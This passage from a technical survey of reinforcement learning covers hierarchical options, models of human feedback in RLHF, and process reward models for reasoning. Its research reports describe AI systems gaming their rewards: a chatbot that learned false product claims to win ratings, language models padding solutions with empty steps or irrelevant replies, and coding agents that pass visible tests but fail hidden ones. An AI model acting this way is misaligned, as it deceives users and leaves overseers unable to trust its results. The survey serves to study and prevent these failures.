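In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Liu and Jing separate this loss from a second one. They observe that a policy for choosing subtasks depends on whether the agent will have to finish them. In a small grid world where each step has a reward of −1, they kept the subtasks fixed and calculated the average return for every combination of training and use.

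| The policy is optimal for an agent that | Return if the agent finishes each subtask | Return if it can switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| Can switch at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that learns to choose subtasks under the rule that it must finish each one gets −12. Allowing it to switch before finishing a subtask saves one step, which is the loss from commitment. Training it for switching saves another three, which is the loss in the learned policy. The policy trained this way gets the best result when it can switch but the worst, −14, when it must finish each subtask, because it relies on being able to change course.

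For hierarchies with two levels, Liu and Jing prove that switching never does worse than finishing, provided that the policy for choosing subtasks is optimal for the way the agent originally used it. This can fail with more levels, because the lower levels may be pursuing rewards that differ from the one being measured, and a new choice by a higher level can then make performance worse. The guarantee still holds if every action available at the levels below is also available to the higher task.

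They also tested agents that learned their options in a grid of four rooms where moves sometimes went astray. In one setting, agents that finished each option took an average of 48.8 steps to reach the goal. Letting the same agents switch options before finishing them reduced this to 41.8, and training for switching reduced it to 16.5. Results varied widely between agents, but both changes lowered the average in all 12 settings, and the change in training usually helped more.

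Liu and Jing let HAC agents switch without retraining them. The agents' success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on a task with random disturbances, but by only two or three percentage points on three other tasks, where it had started between 69% and 92%.

Committing to an option still helps during training. Agents that could switch at every step from the beginning learned less well, probably because they rarely pursued one course long enough to discover anything. Liu and Jing got better results when agents finished their options while collecting experience but learned values as if they could switch.

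### Options at scale

Until recently, most hierarchical agents learned from millions of steps, while ordinary agents routinely learned from billions. This was partly because hierarchical agents trained slowly. At any moment, they are running different policies with different rewards, which makes it hard to process many runs in parallel. Henaff and colleagues solved this by using a single network for the controller and all the options. On the dungeon game NetHack, their system processed 43,000 steps per second, compared with 55 for HIRO, 1,200 for the fastest earlier hierarchical method they tried and 50,000 for an agent without a hierarchy. Their main experiments ran for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks and would have taken 17 years at HIRO's speed.

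The controller chose an option and how long to run it. Its reward was the change in the game score. One option had the same reward, and the other's reward was the change in the agent's health.

This agent clearly outscored agents without a hierarchy, and its score was still rising at the end. Henaff and colleagues also tested the hierarchy and the health reward separately. A hierarchy whose options were rewarded only with the game score did no better than an agent without a hierarchy. Adding the health reward to the score of an agent without a hierarchy didn't help either, because an agent loses health when it fights, so the extra reward discouraged it from fighting at all. A reward for health is useful when the agent is badly hurt and harmful when it should be attacking, and the controller takes this into account by choosing when to use the health option.

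A smaller test shows the delay between healing and its benefit more clearly. The agent had to defeat a horde of zombies too large to fight at once. It could retreat to a temple to heal, but healing took dozens of steps and earned no points. The agent with both options learned to alternate between fighting and healing, and did much better than the other agents, which stopped improving after about five kills.

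Each option in this system learns as if it would keep running after the controller has switched to another, so its values don't change when the controller changes. This avoids much of the instability that HIRO and HAC have to correct. But the health option's values also don't account for what the controller will do with a healthy agent, so only the controller can take the wider plan into account.

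People supplied the option rewards in these experiments. In a further test, a program learned the rewards instead, giving them to options that reached recognisably different states. This was slower but reached similar performance on the two small tasks Henaff and colleagues tried it on.

### Turns and tokens

A language agent's actions divide naturally into turns, each made up of many tokens. Ten turns of 200 tokens make 2,000 successive choices, so information about the final result has a long way to travel back to the early ones. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) report in *ArCHer* that one method that learned values token by token took more than ten days on a task, while imitating successful runs took less than one. Treating each turn as a single action shortens the chain to ten choices, but there are then far too many possible turns to search for the best one.

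ArCHer uses both levels:

1. A critic learns the value of whole turns. It moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ for a turn towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.
2. It estimates the value $V(s)$ of a situation by averaging $Q$ over new turns that the current policy generates there.
3. The policy writes a turn token by token, and its reward at the end of the turn is the estimated advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

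The critic can learn from old runs, while the policy practises by writing new turns for the critic to score, which don't have to be sent to a website or a user. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as standard methods such as PPO.

Unlike in a feudal system, the lower level in ArCHer has no subgoal. Its reward is an estimate of how much the turn helps the whole task. In the credit-assignment example, an accurate critic would give the turn that makes the backup +0.25, whatever happened next in that run. The robot lacked this information when it chose a door. ArCHer also avoids the manager's problem of outdated requests, because the record contains the text that the agent actually sent, and the effect of that text doesn't depend on the current policy.

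The critic is the weak point, because the policy learns to write whatever the critic overrates. Several later methods, including GiGPO and TRACE, still give credit to turns, as ArCHer does, but don't use a learned turn-level critic. T1 has a critic but uses it only as a baseline. No experiment described here compares these methods with ArCHer on the same model and tasks, so it is unclear how much a turn-level critic still adds.

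### When is it worth dividing a task?

In a fully observed environment, dividing a task cannot raise the best return an agent could achieve, because a policy that chooses one basic action at a time can always do as well. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare subtasks to high-level programming languages, which make large projects practical even though assembly code can run faster. They also describe a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves it from learning the movements but may leave it unable to open a door that sticks and needs a jiggle.

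Dividing a task is therefore useful because the agent learns faster, though the evidence for this varies by task. In a large maze of corridors, MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as ordinary Q-learning. But Dietterich was sure that a policy he had written by hand for the maze, using knowledge of the context, beat any policy the agent could learn from separate subtasks. Henaff and colleagues found that agents without a hierarchy could solve all the standard versions of another maze if they trained for long enough. They had to design a harder version, where the robot first has to move away from the goal, before the hierarchy made a difference. In that version, the hierarchical agent succeeded about 70% of the time and the other agents never did.

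If the agent has to discover the subtasks itself, that also takes time and data. Klissarov and colleagues argue that discovery is worthwhile only if the agent will use the subtasks often enough to make up for the time and data spent, for example across many related tasks.

How much a division can cost depends on how much the end states of each subtask differ in value to the rest of the plan. Suppose a subtask treats all its end states as equal, and everything after it stays the same. It passes over a better end state only if another costs less to reach, so the loss each time it runs is at most

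$$\text{loss} \le V_{\text{best end}} - V_{\text{worst end}}$$

For the two doors, the limit is −2 − (−6) = 4, and the actual loss was 2. The limit is 0 when every end state has the same value to the larger task, so the designer can safely reward the subtask on its own. When the values differ widely, the result depends mostly on how the parts fit together, as with software modules that each pass their own tests but fail when combined.

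A designer can check this during training by measuring, as Dietterich suggests, how much the value to the larger task varies among situations that a subtask does not distinguish. A large variation means the subtask is missing a necessary distinction. For an agent that always deletes the table after a backup, the two kinds of copy are worth +10 and −20, so "make a backup" is a poor subtask until it specifies where to put the copy.

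## What do people judge when they rate a single action?

A designer who cannot write a suitable reward can ask people to rate what the agent does. Suppose someone watches the database agent make a backup and has to score that one action. The score might represent the action's immediate reward, its long-run value, or its advantage over what the agent usually does. The table uses the original rewards and assumes that the agent always deletes the database table once it has a backup.

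| What the rating reports | Back up | Stop at once | Delete at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −20 |
| Long-run value | +9 | 0 | −20 |
| Advantage, if the agent usually deletes at once | +29 | +20 | 0 |
| Advantage, if the agent usually backs up | 0 | −9 | −29 |

The clearest case is stopping at once, which has a reward and value of 0 whatever the agent usually does. Its advantage, however, is +20 if the agent usually destroys data and −9 if it usually does the job properly. So if people rate a mediocre action differently when only the agent's habits have changed, they aren't judging its reward alone.

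### An experiment with a virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad" (it walked straight through the green), "alright" (it avoided the green but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

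Each dog's moves followed a script. In the first two rounds each dog behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that detour.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of a bad dog praised the same step that other trainers punished. The trainers' forecasts of value don't explain this difference, because a trainer should, if anything, expect less from a bad dog's next moves.

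The ratings don't match the advantage exactly either. The detour was the alright dog's usual behaviour, so its advantage was 0, but people rated it −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the dog with the best route, or punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment still shows that ratings depend on the agent's past behaviour.

### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) that treats ratings as advantages. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic computes a temporal-difference error, which equals the action's advantage on average if the critic's values are accurate. COACH has no critic and uses the person's rating $f$ instead:

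$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of 0 changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage on average, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves. In practice, trainers have to estimate the policy by watching the agent.

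This lets trainers use methods from animal training. They can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, give more praise for bigger improvements, and stop praising an action once the agent has learned it.

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. It learns to predict the rating of each action and picks the action with the highest predicted rating, without looking ahead. This works well if people report long-run values, since the action with the highest value is the best one, but it can fail if they report advantages.

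Suppose the database agent at first deletes the table immediately, and its trainer rates a backup +29 and stopping +20. A TAMER agent learns to make backups. Backups then have an advantage of 0, so the trainer's ratings for them fall, and so does the agent's predicted rating. Once that prediction drops below 20, the agent stops immediately instead of making a backup, because its predicted rating for stopping still dates from when stopping was an improvement. COACH avoids this problem because a rating of 0 does not change its policy.

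MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot trained with TAMER. They gave it many rewards in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, and trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward, because the weaker praise had lowered its predicted rating for staying still.

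They also tried to teach the robot five behaviours with each algorithm. COACH learned each one in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that built on earlier lessons. One of the researchers did the training, so the test is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

Ratings also lagged behind the robot's actions. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, or 6 to 24 decisions. COACH applied each rating to the decision six steps earlier and used eligibility traces to spread it to the ones before that.

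Neither COACH nor TAMER helps if people report only the immediate reward. A rating of −1 for a backup teaches a COACH agent to make fewer backups, and a TAMER agent prefers stopping, which is rated 0.

### Comparing two segments

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people often compare behaviours instead of giving them numbers. For example, a person watches two segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory, and picks the better one. To learn from these choices, the program needs a model of how people make them. A common form is

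$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2)]}}$$

where $S(\sigma)$ is a score for segment $\sigma$. Under the summed-reward model, the score is the total reward within the segment. The regret model, from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, uses the total optimal advantage instead:

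$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t A^{*}(s_t, a_t)$$

Regret is the negative of the second total. It measures how much expected return the agent lost by not always choosing the best action.

Suppose one segment shows only the backup and the other shows the agent stopping at once. The summed-reward model compares −1 with 0, so it predicts that people will prefer the backup 27% of the time. The regret model compares 0 with −9 and predicts over 99.9%. If both segments showed complete runs from the same start and nothing was random, the two predictions would match. They differ here because the first segment ends before the backup has brought any benefit.

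Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One segment ends just before the crash, and in another the car escapes with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward, because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

To test the models on real choices, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices best, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The regret model still left most of the variation unexplained.

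It also led to good policies more often when there were few choices to learn from. With more choices, both models always produced a policy close to the best.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar field. It also assumes that they ignore luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50, so buying one loses 0.5 on average. Buying a winning ticket gives a total reward of 49, but it was still a mistake, with a regret of 0.5.

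*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a third model that does count luck. It scores a segment by adding the segment's reward to the change in optimal value from start to end, which gives the winning ticket a score of 49. This model is identical to regret when nothing happens by chance, as in the delivery game, so people's choices there can't show which of the two they were using.

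What people judge also depends on how the designer asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge by a particular model by showing them the relevant totals, by training them, or by changing only the question. Showing the totals worked well, but designers can't do this in a real application, where the true reward is unknown. Training also worked well, but for one of the models it failed when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Changing the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

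### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most RLHF methods assume that people compare total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. In that case, these methods learn an estimate of the optimal advantage but treat it as a reward and train an agent to maximise its sum.

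If the estimate is perfect, this mistake doesn't harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the highest possible total from any state is 0. An agent can get that total only by always choosing a best action. The discount factor doesn't change which actions these are.

These scores also make learning easier. They are the shaped rewards that the designer would get by using the optimal values as potentials, so the best action in each state has the highest immediate score. Knox and colleagues found that, in 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with an estimated advantage than with the true reward, and least with the exact advantage. But this training is unnecessary, because the agent could choose the highest-scoring action in each state.

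Problems arise when the estimates are wrong. If two segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change which segment has the higher total. People's choices between them therefore can't determine the constant, even though it can change what the agent does.

Suppose the database agent can also list the tables any number of times, and each listing reduces its reward by 0.1. The optimal advantage of listing is −0.1. If every score is 0.5 too high, each listing scores 0.4, so the agent can keep raising its total by listing the tables forever and never finishing the job.

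Suppose every score is 0.5 too low. Backing up and deleting totals −1, which still beats −9.5 for stopping at once. But if the job took 20 correct steps instead of two, finishing it would total −10, and the agent would stop immediately. An agent that chose the highest-scoring action in each state would do the right thing in both cases, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which action scores highest.

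Knox and colleagues generalise this using loops, segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting or chance events, the agent never ends the run if any loop has a positive total, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total. They compared training on the estimates with choosing the highest score in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the total of the best loop predicted which would do better in 73 of them. All the preferences came from a program that followed the regret model, so the test doesn't show how often people's choices would cause such errors.

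A partial remedy is to include steps after the end of a run, each with a reward of 0, in the segments that people compare. This gives the scores a fixed reference point. In 30 small tasks, it brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly there. The designer could also subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. That removes the problem if people judge by regret, but it can change the best policy if they judge by total reward, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.

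Their analysis also offers a possible explanation for why chatbot developers often ask people to compare single responses, then train the model to maximise each response's score without considering later turns. This is puzzling if the score is a reward, but if it is an optimal advantage, it already includes the response's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is correct. This second interpretation requires people to foresee where each response will lead.

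### Rating after seeing the consequences

People may be poor at predicting the consequences of a response, particularly when the response itself shapes their expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers and proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens next before they judge the response.

In their main setting, a customer chooses between three products and requires a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees the full product details, but the customer has to ask for them. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The method works as follows:

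1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. A rater who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares the service with that of another chatbot.
4. The training program uses these comparisons to adjust the chatbot.

For training, a 70-billion-parameter language model played the customer, the simulator and the rater. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. It had learned to make false claims about the products. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18.

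Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, each of whom made one imaginary purchase. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
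| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, even though one served its customers much worse. However, this study tested the finished chatbots, and no human ratings went into training them. In a separate check, the simulated rater agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the sample was small.

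The method mainly reduces errors that the chatbot can cause. Suppose it persuades a customer that a television has a 90% chance of meeting the requirement, when the true chance is 10%. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the true expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot can raise the customer's estimate by making better promises, but this doesn't raise the simulator's estimate as long as the simulator works from the product details and doesn't see the conversation.

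The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12. But a consistent error would reward the wrong actions. For example, if the simulator always showed backups working, raters would approve of broken ones.

Raters can still miss consequences that come after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that this error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, if later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out everything after 50 steps changes the difference between two options by at most about 0.05. Without discounting, the error has no such limit.

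Nor does seeing one outcome show what the alternatives would have led to. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on ratings after outcomes said that only a 950-dollar model had them, although a 770-dollar one did too. The purchase met the requirement, so a rater who learned only that would be satisfied, but its utility was 770/950, or about 0.81. A single outcome can also reflect luck, as with the winning lottery ticket. (Whether agents should learn from outcomes at all is a separate dispute.)

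For the database agent, the simulation would have to include what the agent does after making a backup. The simulator, rather than the rater, would then have to predict whether the agent will delete the table, and that prediction would go out of date whenever training changed the agent's policy.

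## What goes wrong when steps are scored separately?

Rating every step of a long run by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers train a model on a sample of step ratings and use it to score the remaining steps. This model, called a process reward model, takes a problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution.

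Most of the early work was in mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and others at DeepMind used school word problems to compare feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. Both produced similar numbers of correct answers, but feedback on steps, or from a reward model that imitated it, led to sounder reasoning. With such feedback, 3.4% of solutions with a correct answer had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

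In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI published PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human ratings of single steps. They had a language model write many solutions to each competition problem and a reward model pick one. A process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model.

Lightman's team used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, and training a model on such scores proved harder. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning. It also struggled to tell whether an intermediate step was right, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, it found that a trained reward model is prone to reward hacking and that retraining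 it to keep up takes extra resources.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider literature and finds a similar split. Process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing between solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas ranking its solutions leaves the model unchanged.

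### Why a sum of scores rewards padding

Suppose a process reward model scores two attempts at a problem. One solves it in three sound steps, which score 0.9 each. The other has ten filler steps, such as restating the question, which score 0.5 each because they contain no errors. The sound solution totals 2.7 and the filler totals 5.0, so an agent that maximises the sum learns to write filler.

Summing is the normal way to calculate a return, and it works when each number measures what its step adds. Process scores instead estimate either whether a step is correct or whether the solution can still succeed from there. Adding up the second kind counts the same prospect of success again at every step. The designer in the first section made a similar mistake by rewarding the database agent for the deletion in advance and again when it happened.

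The total also depends on where zero is set on the scoring scale. Subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves the ranking of steps unchanged, but it brings the sound solution's total to 0.9 and the filler's to −1.0.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this failure when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They added the score for each step to a reward for a correct answer, and the model learned to write long solutions made of short, empty steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) without doing either. A later step was a single emoji, but even that scored 0.20 and raised the total, which reached 146.

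The model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training data. It reached 30.6% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The Clip mechanism subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and removes anything above 0:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

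Good steps earn nothing and bad ones carry a penalty, so extra steps can never raise the total.

The Delta mechanism pays the difference between a step's score and the next step's score:

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the reward for the answer covers it. For any step before the last, its process reward and all later ones add up to that step's own score, so the total over the whole solution is the first step's score. The agent gains nothing by making the next step worse, because any increase in the current reward lowers the sum of the later rewards by the same amount.

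The table applies these repairs to the padding example, and also shows the results of taking the lowest score and of rewarding progress. The progress calculation treats each score as another model's chance of solving the problem after that step, with a starting chance of 0.5.

| How the scores combine | Three sound steps | Ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | −4.0 |
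| Delta | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Progress | 0.4 | 0 |

All four repairs rank the sound solution higher. Averaging the step scores would too, at 0.9 against 0.5, but filler can raise an average if it scores better than the steps around it. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, the padded version had a higher average score than the original.

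Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it can change which policy is best because the total depends on the opening step's score, and the agent chooses that step. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and process scores a weight of 1, so an opening step that scores 0.4 higher adds as much to the expected reward as an 8-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer.

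Trained with Clip and Delta together, the small model solved 31.4% of MATH. This undid the damage from summing but was only 0.9 points better than rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when each model gave its single most likely answer, and from +0.4 to +1.8 when the models sampled their answers at random. Most of the benefit of Clip and Delta therefore came from preventing the process scores from doing harm.

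### PURE and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) \text{ if } t \le w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ if } t > w$$

The idea comes from choosing between finished solutions, where researchers often score each one by its weakest step. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, however good the others are. Adding steps also can't raise the minimum score. To use the minimum in ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, then add up the results as usual.

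They trained their process reward model on PRM800K, then trained three language models on about 8,000 competition problems. They trained each language model in three ways: with a reward for correct answers, with process scores alone, and with process scores plus a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Language model | Before training | Answers only | Process scores only | Process scores and a tenth of the answers |
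|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On one of the tests, the runs with process scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of runs trained on answers alone. When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy before training.

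The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks. The average was 5 points higher than with training on answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a 40-question test on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four tests was 0.6 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run. Still, the combination had the highest average for all three models, so a small real benefit is plausible.

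### Is summation the main cause?

Changing only how the scores were combined prevented the early collapse, which is good evidence that summing them caused it. But only one of the three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed came from summing the scores.

When the step scores were summed, the model learned to think about a problem without solving it. Its solutions began with a few steps of general thinking, which scored well, and then moved to calculations, which scored badly if they contained a mistake. Training therefore favored the thinking until the model stopped writing calculations.

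In another case, the model put its whole solution into one step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the baseline, the average that the training program subtracts to calculate an advantage. They had subtracted an average process reward at each step, which penalised solutions with more steps even when their total rewards were equal. They fixed the problem by calculating the baseline per token.

One reward hack remained after the switch to using the minimum step score. At training step 270, a model trained on process scores alone began to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or no answer at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these responses as harmless openings, regardless of whether a solution followed. This happened in every run that used only process scores. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented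 it.

Taking the minimum therefore delayed reward hacking from training step 25 to training step 270 but didn't stop it. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that summation isn't always the problem, since Clip keeps the sum and still trains stably. The early collapse seems to come from summing scores that reward a step merely for being present. The later collapse comes from errors in the scores themselves, so no rule for combining them can remove it.

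### What happens to an agent that corrects itself?

Suppose a model makes a mistake in its second step, notices it in the third and finishes correctly, with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Another model makes the same mistake and builds on it, with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution gives both models 0.2.

A minimum therefore penalises the mistake but doesn't reward the correction, because every step after the worst one has a process return of 0. The sound opening step also gets a return of only 0.2. Cheng and colleagues defend this low return by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one.

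A reward for the final answer supplies the missing incentive to correct mistakes, because only the corrected solution receives it. PURE's mixed version, however, gives this reward on only a tenth of the problems. Cheng and colleagues agree that checking and revising earlier work improves reasoning, but their accuracy figures don't separate corrected solutions from those that were right throughout.

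The other repairs handle corrections better. With Delta, the process return from the correcting step equals that step's score, 0.9. If the same scores are chances of success and the starting chance is 0.5, the progress at each step is +0.4, −0.7, +0.7 and 0, so the correction recovers the 0.7 lost to the mistake.

Scoring a sequence by its lowest step reward also fails when a necessary step has a negative reward. Backing up and then deleting gives the database agent rewards of −1 and +10, so the minimum is −1. Stopping at once gives 0, so an agent trained on the minimum would never make a backup. Using the minimum suits proofs, where every step should be correct, better than plans, where some steps have low rewards but make higher rewards possible later.

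### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the idea that process rewards should measure correctness. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer. They instead reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success, but they measure that chance with a different policy, $\mu$, which they call the prover. The reward is the ordinary advantage, calculated for the prover instead of the agent and written $A^{\mu}(s,a)$. To estimate it, they let the prover finish many partial solutions and count how often it gets the right answer. They then train a model to predict the result. In training, the agent's credit for a step is

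$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

The prover has to differ from the agent because reinforcement learning already uses the agent's own advantages. Adding them again would only make the same update larger. The prover's ability matters too. In the database example, suppose three provers take over the task, and success means deleting the table with a backup in place.

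| Prover | Chance of success before the backup | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deletes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a backup 40% of the time, then always deletes | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Always does the whole job | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the middle prover's results show that the backup helped. The weakest prover fails with or without it, and the strongest succeeds either way because it would have made the backup itself.

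Setlur and colleagues often build a prover by letting a model try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose a good step raises a weak model's chance of success from 2% to 6%. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from about 8% to 22%, which makes the step much easier to recognise. But if the step raises the model's chance from 50% to 75%, a prover with 32 attempts succeeds almost every time before and after the step, so the step becomes hard to recognise.

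Experiments by Setlur and colleagues support this. When they used process rewards to search for solutions with a 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. They also used reinforcement learning to train models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding process rewards made accuracy on mathematics problems more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed about a sixth as much training to match the outcome-only result. The smaller model was the best prover for both, even though the models being trained soon became stronger than it.

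They also tried rewarding each step for the chance of success after it, estimated with a strong prover. The agent learned to rephrase the question over and over without solving it. A strong prover can still succeed after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned nearly the full reward. This is the padding problem again, and subtracting the chance of success before the step solves it because a rephrasing doesn't change that chance.

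The total progress over a run is the prover's final chance of solving the problem minus its starting chance, so filler can't increase it. But like TRACE, this method credits each step without adding up all later changes, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply. If the steps that help the prover differ from those that help the agent, the rewards can push training in the wrong direction. The method also needs problems with known answers to estimate the prover's chances.

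### When every feature passes but the program fails

The same problem arises when designers score the parts of a product instead of the steps that made it. A coding agent may produce more code than anyone can review, so its developers rely on automated tests, many of which check one feature at a time.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a benchmark published in May, measured how far such tests can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a full written specification and a set of visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked in combination, without adding any requirements to the specification. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates:

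$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

In one task, the agents had to build a database that runs SQL queries. They often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, because the parts had no shared record of the columns.

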